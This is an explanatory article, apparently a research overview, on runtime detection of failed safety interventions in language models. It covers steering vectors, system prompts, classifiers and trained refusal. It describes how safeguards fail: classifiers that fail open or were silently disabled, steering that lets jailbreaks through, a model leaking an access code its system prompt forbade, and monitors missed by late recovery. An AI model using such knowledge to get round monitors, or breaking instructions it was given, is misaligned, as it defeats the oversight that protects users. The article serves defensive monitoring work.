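# Detecting at runtime that a safety intervention failed to take effect

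## What it means for an intervention to work on a single query

Companies that offer a language model to the public usually add interventions to make its behaviour safer, such as standing instructions, a second program that screens the conversation, an adjustment to the model's internal numbers, or extra training that teaches it to refuse certain requests. Developers test these interventions over hundreds or thousands of queries and report how much less often the model misbehaves on average. That average is a poor guide to what happened on a single query. The intervention may have improved the answer, left it unchanged or made it worse, and a deployer who sees only the answer often cannot tell which. Runtime detection is the attempt to find out for each query while the system is running.

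### How a model turns text into an answer

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes a new list from the previous layer's lists for that token and all earlier ones. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation, or hidden state.

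After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into next-token probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. If asked for something dangerous, the model might give 0.7 to "I" (the start of "I can't help with that") and 0.2 to "Sure". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

Activations hold much information about the text, and a probe can extract some of it with little computation. To build one, a researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits one weight for each number in the activation vector. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability, in this case that the request is harmful.

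### Where the four interventions act

A steering vector acts in the middle of the model. It is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as an activation, that represents a direction from one behaviour towards another. A common recipe averages the activations over texts that show a trait and subtracts the average over texts that lack it; Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used fifty texts of each sort. During generation the software adds the vector at one chosen layer:

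h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the layer would otherwise have produced, v is the steering vector, and α sets how strongly it is applied. Every later layer then works from the altered activation.

A system prompt acts at the input, as text from the deployer that the software places before the user's message. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the order as system, user, conversation history, then tool output, such as a fetched email. Training makes the model tend to follow this ranking, but the model processes the system prompt as tokens like any others, and nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that it will follow them over conflicting instructions.

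A safety classifier is separate from the model and labels the prompt, the answer or both. The surrounding software blocks the text if the label is bad enough. Trained refusal is encoded in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, so it has no separate part to inspect or switch off. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes external filters, which a deployer can update without changing the model, from training, which shapes the model's own behaviour.

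### The per-query effect

Let Y₁ be what the system does on a query with the intervention in place, and Y₀ what it would have done on the same query without it. The per-query effect is the difference between Y₁ and Y₀. This effect is counterfactual because an ordinary run produces only Y₁.

How hard it is to recover Y₀ depends on the intervention. For a steering vector, the deployer can set α to zero and run the query again. For a system prompt, the deployer can delete the prompt and rerun the query. Running a query with and without the intervention is called a paired run, and it takes extra computation. Y₀ is easy to recover for a classifier that screens answers, because the software already has the unblocked answer. Trained refusal is harder, because the right comparison is the model before its safety training, and most deployers have no copy of that model.

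If each answer is simply safe or unsafe, there are four possible cases.

| | Safe without the intervention | Unsafe without the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Safe with it | No difference: the answer was safe anyway | Success: the intervention prevented harm |
| Unsafe with it | Backfire: the intervention caused harm | Failure: the harm happened regardless |

A safe answer doesn't show that the intervention worked, because the model might have answered safely without it. Suppose a model would answer 90 of 100 queries safely on its own, and a deployer adds an intervention that fixes four of the ten bad answers and spoils one of the good ones. The deployer now sees 93 safe answers, but the intervention is responsible for only four of them, and it failed on six of the ten queries that needed it. An unsafe answer is a little more informative because it rules out success, but it doesn't show whether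 the intervention failed or backfired.

Fan and colleagues steered three small models towards 150 traits, using 50 prompts, and found that some prompts produced the trait without steering. For example, a request to summarise an academic paper gets a formal tone whether or not the model is steered towards formality. They excluded such pairs of prompt and trait so that any success they counted would be an effect of steering. A deployer cannot exclude queries, so in these cases it remains unclear whether steering produced the trait.

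An intervention can damage an answer that still counts as safe. Fan and colleagues label each steered answer as under-steered (the trait is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt). In their example of over-steering, a model steered to use emojis answers "What is machine learning?" with only a row of emojis, which a harm classifier would pass. The software also samples tokens at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one run and compliance on the next with no intervention at all. Strictly, the effect of an intervention is therefore a change in probabilities, such as a drop in the chance of an unsafe answer from 30% to 5%. Comparing one answer with the intervention to one without it gives only a single sample from each distribution.

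### Where an intervention can fail

Between the deployer's decision to intervene and the user's screen there are several places where the effect can disappear.

- The intervention was never applied. The software dropped the system prompt, the steering code did not run, or the classifier returned no verdict.
- Later layers cancelled it. The push was present at the steering layer and had faded a few layers on. To follow this, Fan and colleagues record activations at the steering layer and at six further distances, up to 15 layers beyond it.
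- It changed the activations but not the answer. Something similar happens with system prompts. Kariyappa and Suh describe a model under orders never to reveal an access code. Its written reasoning noted the rule correctly, and its answer then restated the system prompt as pseudocode, code included.
- It changed the answer in the wrong direction. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, gave steered models multiple-choice questions. On their hallucination task, the unsteered Llama-2-7B-Chat picked the intended option 58% of the time. With a steering vector built by principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main direction of variation in data, it did so 28% of the time. For the score to fall that far, steering must have backfired on at least 30% of the questions.
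- It worked at first and then lapsed. Kariyappa and Suh told the model Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English and later asked it for French. With one unrelated exchange in between, it obeyed the system prompt in 61.7% of trials. With eight, it never did.

The distinction matters because a check that catches one of these failures can miss the next. A deployer can confirm that the steering code ran without learning whether the answer is good, and can't tell from a bad answer alone whether to look for a better vector or fix a bug.

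### Interventions that were never applied

This simple failure has the best-documented incident, which Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026). The company runs classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with this safeguard, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking.

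The same flag switched off the logging, which is probably why the gap lasted eleven months. A classifier that never runs raises no alarms, so it looks the same as one that sees only harmless traffic. To find out what had gone through, Anthropic had to run another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human turn in the raw transcripts. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Constantin reports that 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. This is fairly reassuring about the harm done, provided Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous biology well, but much less reassuring about detection. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company's main worry is the likelihood of other gaps like this one. He adds that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers,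 he would think it likely that they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak, an input written to get past a model's safety measures. Anthropic has since announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it has begun building controls to stop its staff from accidentally running agents with weakened protections.

The checks for this kind of failure are cheap, and each intervention has its own.

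For a system prompt, the log should contain the exact text that reached the model, after the software filled in its templates and trimmed the conversation to length, because that text can differ from the intended prompt in the configuration file.

To check a steering vector, one can run the same tokens with and without steering and subtract the activations. The formula above gives the exact difference to expect, apart from rounding. It should be zero below the steering layer and αv at that layer. A difference of zero at the steering layer means the steering code did not run.

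For trained refusal, confirm that the server loaded the intended version of the model, for example by comparing a checksum of its weights.

For a classifier to work on a query, it must return a verdict for that request. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* gives an example of a complete verdict, which includes, for each category such as hate or violence, a severity level and a true-or-false field for whether the filter blocked the text. The system must also act on the verdict. LiteLLM, software that relays requests to language models, has a logging-only mode in which the filter records a match but lets the text through. This mode is useful for trials but dangerous if someone forgets to turn it off.

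All of these checks should run on the route that real traffic takes, because a filter that works in a test window may never run when an agent calls the same model by another route.

#### When the classifier times out

A classifier sometimes crashes or takes too long to return a verdict on a request. The system can then let the request through, which is called failing open, or block it, which is called failing closed.

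According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the Azure OpenAI service completes a request without filtering if the filter is down or cannot finish in time. The response still has status code 200, the web code for success, and contains the generated text. The only sign of the failure is an error object in the content_filter_results field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. An application that ignores the field will show its users unfiltered text and record a normal request.

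Checking for an error message is weaker than checking for the filter's verdict. One of Microsoft's examples of a response that passed the filters includes no filtering details, so a missing error message does not prove that the filter ran. Where the service returns full annotations, code can require them and treat their absence as a third outcome, separate from "safe" and "unsafe". There is some reason to require them, because if long or strange inputs slow a classifier down, the unfiltered requests will not be a random sample of traffic.

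Failing closed blocks useful answers along with harmful ones. In *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, Pan (2026) describes a pattern he sees in engineers' incident reviews. The main model is healthy all night, but every user request fails for forty minutes because the classifier in front of it times out and the error handler turns each timeout into a refusal. Pan objects that the engineer who set it up that way never thought of it as a decision. Some products make it an explicit setting, including Hadrian, another piece of software that sits between applications and models.

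Outages of this sort are ordinary. On 27 October 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare posted *Issues with AI Security for Apps*, a notice of intermittent failures in its detection of unsafe topics. Cloudflare did not say whether the affected requests went through, which is what a customer would most want to know.

### Before, during and after the answer

A monitor can ask whether an intervention will fail, is failing or did fail, and the evidence available is different each time.

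Before generation, a monitor can check only the input. Kariyappa and Suh built one that looks for conflicts between the latest message and higher-ranking instructions before the system releases an answer. It can prevent a bad answer altogether, but it cannot catch a model that understands the rule and breaks it anyway, as with the access code.

During generation, the first tokens and their activations become available. Fan and colleagues predict whether steering will succeed from at most the first six tokens, early enough to stop and try another steering strength. The prediction can still be wrong because the rest of the text has not been generated.

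Checking after the model has responded provides the most evidence, because the whole answer is available, but the harm may already be done. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds, stating among other things whether the request was potentially harmful and whether it refused. By default, Hadrian checks streamed answers, which appear on the user's screen as the model writes them, only after the stream has ended.

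### Measuring how good a monitor is

Most monitors produce a score for each query, and the deployer raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a monitor scores ten queries, and someone later establishes that the intervention failed on four of them.

| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

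With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags five queries, three of which are real failures. Recall, the share of real failures it flags, is three of four, or 75%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is two of six, or 33%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is three of five, or 60%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.67 here. In deployment, failures are usually much rarer than four in ten, so even with a small false positive rate, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags.

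Unlike these figures, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Four failures and six non-failures make 24 pairs, and the failure scores higher in 20 of them, for an AUROC of 0.83.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A monitor can rank queries well and still give probabilities too poorly calibrated to act on. The five highest scores average 0.70, and 60% of those queries were failures; the five lowest average 0.22, and 20% were failures. That is decent calibration for ten queries. Halving every score would preserve the order, and therefore the AUROC of 0.83, but the five highest scores would average 0.35 even though 60% of those queries were failures, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch no failures.

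Published results rarely give all of these at once. Fan and colleagues report a macro-F1 of about 0.7, the average of separate F1 scores for under-steering, success and over-steering, on traits absent from their predictor's training data. Zhang and colleagues report recall at a 1% false positive rate. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because they measure recall against another classifier, their figures omit any harm that both methods missed. A flag also marks a harmful request, which Claude may well have refused. Even a refusal gives only Y₁, and does not show which intervention produced it or whether the model needed one.

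## Why steering vectors fail on particular inputs

A steering vector is the same for every query, so it can suit some queries but not others. Researchers who compared individual answers with and without steering found that a vector with a good average effect often shifts the answers to around a third of queries in the wrong direction.

### Building a vector from pairs of answers

Most of this evidence concerns one method, contrastive activation addition. It starts from multiple-choice questions in which one option shows the trait and the other does not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis (Braun, 2025), gives an example for short-sightedness that asks whether the model would prefer (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The researcher runs the model on this question twice, once with "(B" filled in as the answer and once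 with "(A", and records the activation at the answer letter each time. The two texts are identical up to that letter, so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what they share and leaves the difference that the choice makes.

The steering vector is the average of these differences over N training questions:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the option that shows the trait, yᵢ⁻ is the other option, and a is the activation at the chosen layer. Researchers shuffle whether A or B labels the trait option, so that v does not just encode the letter.

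Averaging the differences removes noise, but it also hides cases where they point in different directions. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and three training questions gave the differences (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, 0). Their average, v, is (1, 0). The first two differences point roughly the same way as v, and the third points the opposite way. On a query like the third, adding v would push the model away from the trait. Collecting more questions does not help if their differences still point in conflicting directions, because the average only becomes a more precise estimate of a direction that is wrong for some of them.

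Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. This works if the model represents the trait along one straight direction that stays the same in every context. Braun concludes that this assumption is too simple for many traits.

### How often the push goes the wrong way

Researchers count wrong-way queries using the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into next-token probabilities. For each query, they subtract the logit of the other option from the logit of the trait option, once with steering and once without. The per-query effect is the change in this gap, measured on a single token. If steering lowers the gap from 1.2 to 0.7, it has moved that query the wrong way by 0.5, although the model still picks the trait option. The share of wrong-way queries is therefore not the share of answers that steering changed for the worse. It also leaves out failures where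 steering pushes in the right direction but too weakly to change the answer.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report this variation question by question, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors for 40 datasets, each covering one behaviour, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. In several datasets, steering moved the model's answers away from the intended behaviour on almost half the questions. Where steering was weak on average, the questions often fell into two clusters, and in some datasets steering moved answers towards the behaviour in one cluster and away from it in the other.

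Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would fix this. Using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, they trained each vector on 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They built seven types of training prompt by combining three ingredients: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. All seven types produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly best. Depending on the prompt type, the vectors pushed the model the wrong way on 29% to 43% of test questions. This share varied much more between behaviours, from 3% for one dataset to 50% for another.

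The seven prompt types also gave different vectors for the same behaviour. Some pairs pointed in nearly the same direction and others were almost at right angles, yet the vectors performed about equally well. This suggests that each behaviour probably doesn't have a single correct direction that a more careful method would find.

These figures come from small models, one of them released in 2023, answering questions where a single letter stands for a behaviour. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to a current model writing free text. Other steering methods have also given inconsistent results, though. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues) tested three of them on up to 36 models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the results varied substantially.

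#### What the vector picks up by accident

Part of the variation comes from how the answer options are labelled. Tan and colleagues found that a vector often worked better when the trait option had a particular label, such as A rather than B, or "Yes" rather than "No". This happened even though they had balanced the labels in the training data, which is the usual remedy. The favoured label differed between datasets. Steering worked better when the trait option was B in a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals, and when it was A in one about the model's awareness of being a language model. The labels explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

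Answer letters are easy to check because a multiple-choice test has so few of them. In free text, a steering vector could depend on length, tone or topic in the same way, but the data would have no column showing it.

Whether a steering vector works also depends on the surrounding prompt. Tan and colleagues built vectors under an ordinary prompt, then applied them where the system prompt or the user asked for more or less of the trait. Datasets where steering worked well under the first prompt mostly showed good results under the second, more consistently on Llama than on Qwen. Transfer tended to be worse when the new prompt had already changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This is a problem for safety work, which uses steering to make a model do something it would not otherwise do.

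### Two predictors that rate the vector

Braun and colleagues found two measurements on the training data that predict how reliable a vector will be.

The first is agreement among the training differences. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(d, v) = d·v / (‖d‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the toy example above, the three differences have cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.89 and −1 with their average, for a mean of 0.28. Datasets with a higher mean had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering moved the model the wrong way.

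The second is separation. Take the activations for the trait answers and for the other answers, and mark where each falls along the line through the two groups' averages. If the groups form two tight clumps, the vector connects two distinct states of the model. If they overlap, it doesn't. The discriminability index puts a number on this:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

The μs are the two groups' averages along the line, and the σs are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Steering was again more reliable when d′ was higher.

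Both numbers take little compute, and a deployer can calculate them before launch and drop a vector that scores badly. But they are properties of the dataset and the vector, so they are the same for every query. A deployer who learns that a vector moves 30% of questions the wrong way still doesn't know whether it will do so for an incoming query.

Braun's thesis defines a position for a single activation on the same line, with 1 at the average for answers that show the trait and −1 at the average for the others. A monitor could compute this position for a live query, but it describes the activation before steering, and the outcome also depends on how later layers process the steered activation.

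### From the vector to the layer and the prompt

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) comes closer to predicting whether steering will work on an individual query. The method uses the logit lens, which takes an activation from the middle of the model and converts it into next-token scores with the step the model normally applies to its last activation. For "Paris is the capital of", one can check at each layer whether "France" already has the highest score. A layer's linear accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right token scores highest at that layer.

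Linear accuracy predicts how well steering works because both depend on the model's output step. Steering changes the answer only if that step turns the steering direction into a higher score for the wanted token. Billa tested 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid, on five models. Ranking the pairs by their best linear accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how well steering worked on them, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, where 1 means an identical order.

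Some of that success comes from easy cases, because concepts with an accuracy near zero hardly steer at all. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models and stays above 0.8 on the other three. Billa suggests not attempting this kind of steering when the best layer scores below 0.05, and expecting it to be viable above 0.1.

Steering can have no effect simply because it is applied at the wrong layer. People often steer at the middle layer. Billa tried to steer the small model Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris at layer 13 of 26, and the text did not change. With steering at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". A deployer who had picked layer 13 would see steering fail on every query and might waste time looking for the cause in the inputs.

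#### Four kinds of failed prompt

Even at the best layer, steering failed on some prompts, meaning that the wanted token did not rank first. Billa computed five features for each of these prompts and grouped the prompts with a clustering algorithm. One feature is the projection, which measures how far the activation already lies along the steering direction. Another is sensitivity, which measures how much the output scores move when a tiny random change is added to the activation. The shares below are ranges over three groups of prompts.

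| Type | Share of failures | What the activation looks like | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | Negative projection: it lies on the far side from the concept | Treat it as a gap in the model's knowledge, not a fault in the steering |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | All five features match those of successful prompts | Look at the full next-token probabilities, where the right token ranks second to fifth |
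| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | High sensitivity, and far from the typical activation | Try a neighbouring layer |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Very low sensitivity and a low projection | Billa gives no remedy, only the diagnosis that the model does not process the prompt |

This list is useful because the types of failure call for different responses. None of the suggested remedies is to increase the steering strength, even though that is the obvious reaction to a failure.

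The four types, however, help diagnose failures more than detect them, because Billa sorted prompts that had already failed, whereas a monitor first has to tell failures from successes. A monitor with only these five features would miss failures of the second type, unless it also raised false alarms on the successes that look just like them. The clusters are also not very distinct, scoring between 0.32 and 0.59 on a standard measure of separation where 1 is perfect. The prompts were one-word completions such as "2 + 5 =", where the right answer is a single token. Billa did try refusal in one small model, where subtracting the refusal direction at layer 0 changed nothing and subtracting it at layer 13 made the model comply. The point about layers therefore seems to hold for safety behaviour, but whether the four types do is untested.

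### Reading a trait is not the same as controlling it

Even if a probe accurately detects a trait in the activations, steering along the probe's direction may not change the trait. In Billa's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, probes identified the concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. For one group of prompts, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.35 at the best layer for steering. Each activation in this model has 2,304 numbers, so a probe can nearly always find some combination of them that separates two groups, whether or not the later layers use that combination.

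In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model about real things and about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things. The researchers then took the average difference between fake and real activations, a direction that separated the two perfectly, and added it during generation. This moved the model's behaviour the wrong way, so that it refused less often and fabricated more.

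They then compared directions that detect fake entities with a direction that produces refusals, which they built from the model's output weights for words like "cannot". One detection direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the refusal direction and another −0.06, so both were nearly perpendicular to it. Near the end of the model, a tendency to copy the name in the question outweighs the signal that the name is fake. For the Norlandia question, the logit lens there gives the fragment "Nor" a probability of about 99%, and removing the detection signal barely changes that.

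Galeone and colleagues tested whether this angle predicts which behaviours can be steered and found that it does not. Their second behaviour was whether the model wraps its output in code formatting. Steering controlled this on every query, even though a detector built independently from activations was again almost at right angles to the direction that worked. A better sign was whether the controlling direction could also detect the behaviour. It detected formatting almost perfectly, but its AUROC for fabrication was about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to establish this as a general rule.

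Tilting the detecting direction 15 degrees towards refusal raised the refusal rate on plausible-sounding fakes, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", from 13% to 60%, with one wrong refusal in 55 real questions. The model still answered 12 of the 30 fakes as though they were real, and because the probe separates fake from real so well, the probe's reading is little help in picking out those 12. The main lesson for runtime detection is that a clear probe reading shows the information is present in the model, but the model may still ignore it when answering.

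### Steering that passes the usual checks

Developers usually test whether a steering vector changes the target behaviour and preserves general ability. Goyal and Daumé (2026) show in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* how much these tests can miss. They steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They computed the steering direction in five ways. In the main experiment, the training examples also included refusals of harmful requests, so that the models would keep refusing them.

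On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a steering vector built from average differences raised compliance with harmless requests from 84% to 92%. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics did not change significantly, nor did safety on plainly harmful requests, which a guard model rated at 0.97 without steering and 0.93 with it. Most developers would release a model with these results, but when the researchers put jailbreak text in front of the harmful requests, steering lowered the safety score from 0.55 to 0.27.

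The same thing happened in all 20 combinations of model and method, with drops of 5 to 30 points. These are backfires, since the unsteered model would have resisted the attacks. One of the five methods removes any component along the direction for genuine refusal from the vector, and its drop on the same Llama model was 25 points.

Steering vectors may fail on jailbreaks because jailbreaks disguise harmful requests as harmless ones. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful requests with a jailbreak in front have activations close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that increases compliance for activations in that region increases it for both. Developers could add known jailbreaks to their tuning data, but Goyal and Daumé doubt that this would protect against new ones. Attackers also choose inputs that cause failures, so the failure rate on ordinary traffic is a poor estimate of the rate under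 attack.

Ding and colleagues choose one steering strength on separate calibration data and keep it fixed, as a deployer would. A method has to pass three tests: control the behaviour on clean questions, preserve general ability, and keep working when the wording around the question changes. Of eight combinations of model and method evaluated on refusal, none passed the first test and only one passed the third.

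Some changes to the prompt affected steering much more than others. For the hallucination task on Llama-2-7B-Chat, contrastive activation addition gave the intended option an average probability of 0.78 on unmodified questions. Rewriting the prompt template lowered this to 0.72, and adding a role for the model to play lowered it to 0.67. Encoding the question in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, lowered it to 0.49. Role prompts sometimes helped. On the refusal task, one raised the larger Llama model's score from 0.75 to 0.86.

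The Base64 result of 0.49 is about chance with two options, and a model of this size may be unable to read the encoded question. The benchmark's robustness score divides the steered result under stress by the steered result on clean text, so it does not distinguish a vector that stopped working from a question the model could not understand. Running the encoded question with and without steering would distinguish them. For anyone building a monitor, the more worrying finding is that in one of the benchmark's case studies, steering still shifted the activations strongly and consistently under stress, but the behaviour failed anyway.

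### Does steering weaken as models improve?

Nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that the problem will get worse. If steering is too weak, the model recovers and continues as it would have without it, and if steering is too strong, the text becomes incoherent. More capable models should be better at recovering, so the range of strengths that work should narrow and might eventually disappear.

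The post supports this with a small test on the Gemma 3 family, in which models steered towards "owl" were asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still solve simple coding problems. The larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl". Two further questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend.

That is thin evidence, as the post's author partly admits. Safety vectors rarely have to force a model to state a false fact, which may be unusually hard because larger models probably store facts more redundantly. Commenters objected that the test used the simplest kind of steering and should have covered more layers. One reported that a different method showed no clear decline across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

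Other results on model size are mixed. Galeone and colleagues found that a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model resisted the steering that worked on the 2-billion-parameter one. But in Billa's tests on the Pythia family, the number of steerable concepts rose with size, from 5 of 23 in the smallest model to 9 of 23 at 2.8 billion parameters, and then levelled off. Billa also cites work at Anthropic that found directions for 171 emotion concepts that affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, so steering still worked in a far larger model.

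*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports the most direct test of whether models can recover while steering is still on. The researchers steered models towards content unrelated to the user's request. Llama-3.3-70B recovered partway through its answer in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so in less than 1%. Added instructions made recovery about four times as common, so a system prompt could change how often steering fails. Switching off 26 internal features linked to recovery reduced it by a quarter.

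This supports part of the forum argument, since recovery does occur and was more common in the largest model tested. But at 3.8%, it is a much smaller problem than the steering in the wrong direction that Braun and colleagues measured in a model a tenth of the size. One large model also isn't enough to establish a trend, so for now the claim that steering will soon stop working looks too strong.

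Monitors that decide early have difficulty with models that recover from steering later in an answer. According to the plain-language summary of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering*, the model writes something like "wait, that's not right" in the middle of an answer and returns to the original task. Fan and colleagues' predictor uses at most the first six tokens, and an answer that later recovers may look exactly like one where the steering held up to that point.

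## Comparing activations with and without steering

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) confirmed on six newer models and 38 datasets that steering vectors work better on average when their training activations separate cleanly. To tell whether steering is working on a single query, a monitor can instead measure how the vector changes the activations while the model answers. Fan and colleagues do this with their predictor, SteerBoost.

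### Two passes over the same tokens

SteerBoost works in four steps.

1. The model begins its answer with steering on and writes up to six tokens. The software saves the activations for tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6 at seven layers, from the steering layer to 15 layers above it.
2. The software switches steering off and runs the prompt and those same tokens through the model again. The model writes nothing this time, so a single pass is enough.
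3. At each of the 28 combinations of token and layer, the software compares the steered activation with the unsteered one.
4. A classifier turns the comparisons into one of three labels: under-steered, successful or over-steered.

In the second step, the unsteered model processes the steered answer instead of writing its own, so both passes process identical tokens. The weights are also the same, and the second pass involves no random sampling, so apart from rounding, only the vector can make the activations differ. If the unsteered model wrote its own answer, it might begin "Machine learning is" where the steered one began "Great question!" The activations would then differ partly because the words differ, and subtracting them would mix the vector's effect with the effect of the different wording.

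This comparison can understate the effect of steering, because the unsteered pass runs on the tokens written under steering, not on the answer the model would have given without it. If the vector makes the model open with an emoji, that emoji may make further emojis more likely even in the unsteered pass. The measured difference then shrinks, even though the later emojis also result from steering. Only a comparison of complete answers, generated with and without steering, captures this part of the effect.

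### Four measurements of the difference

Let h be the unsteered activation at some token and layer, h̃ the steered activation at the same place, and v the steering vector. SteerBoost computes four quantities:

- Steering affinity, cos(h̃, v), measures how closely the steered activation points along the steering vector.
- Deviation norm, ‖h̃ − h‖, measures how far steering moved the activation.
- Directional similarity, cos(h̃, h), measures how much of its original direction the activation kept.
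- Deviation alignment, cos(h̃ − h, v), measures how much of the movement went in the intended direction.

In a two-dimensional example, the steering vector is v = (0, 1) and the unsteered activation is h = (2, 0). The table compares two possible steered activations.

| | Query A: h̃ = (2, 0.8) | Query B: h̃ = (2.6, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Change, h̃ − h | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.1) |
| Steering affinity | 0.37 | 0.04 |
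| Deviation norm | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Directional similarity | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Deviation alignment | 1.00 | 0.16 |

On query A, the whole change was along v. On query B, the activation moved about three quarters as far, but nearly all of that movement was at right angles to v. A monitor that checked only the size of the change would pass both queries, but deviation alignment distinguishes them.

Steering adds αv to the activations at the steering layer, so deviation alignment there is 1 for every query and deviation norm is α times the length of v. These two measurements can differ between queries only at later layers, where the shift may have disappeared. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at one layer shifted the activations there, but the shift was gone a few layers later and the model's behaviour did not change. When steering was applied across a range of layers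 instead, the effect lasted to the output.

Low alignment at a late layer doesn't always mean that steering failed, though, because the layers in between can change the direction of the steering vector's effect. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) added vectors at layer 28 of a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had trained to report when it was being steered, and measured the resulting change in activations at layer 41. A rescaled copy of the original vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with that change. A linear map fitted to other concepts, which could rotate the vector as well as rescale it, reached a similarity of 0.85, so the effect had persisted in a different direction. A fixed rule such as "raise an alarm when alignment falls below 0.5" would therefore give false alarms at some layers, and a classifier has to learn what alignment is normal at each layer.

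The size of the change is also hard to interpret on its own. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) divides it by the length of the original activation, ‖h̃ − h‖ / ‖h‖, because the same α can produce a small relative change at one layer and a large one at another. Queries A and B score 0.40 and 0.30 on this scale. SteerBoost's deviation norm has no such correction, so a threshold learned on one model would be of little use on another.

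Effective steering vectors can be very large. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to put words in the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. Their vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median change that a correct demonstration of the task produced in the activations. The vectors did very little when scaled down to the size of that change. These are two hand-picked settings, but they suggest that a monitor which treats unusual activations as failures would also flag successful steering.

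### Turning the measurements into a verdict

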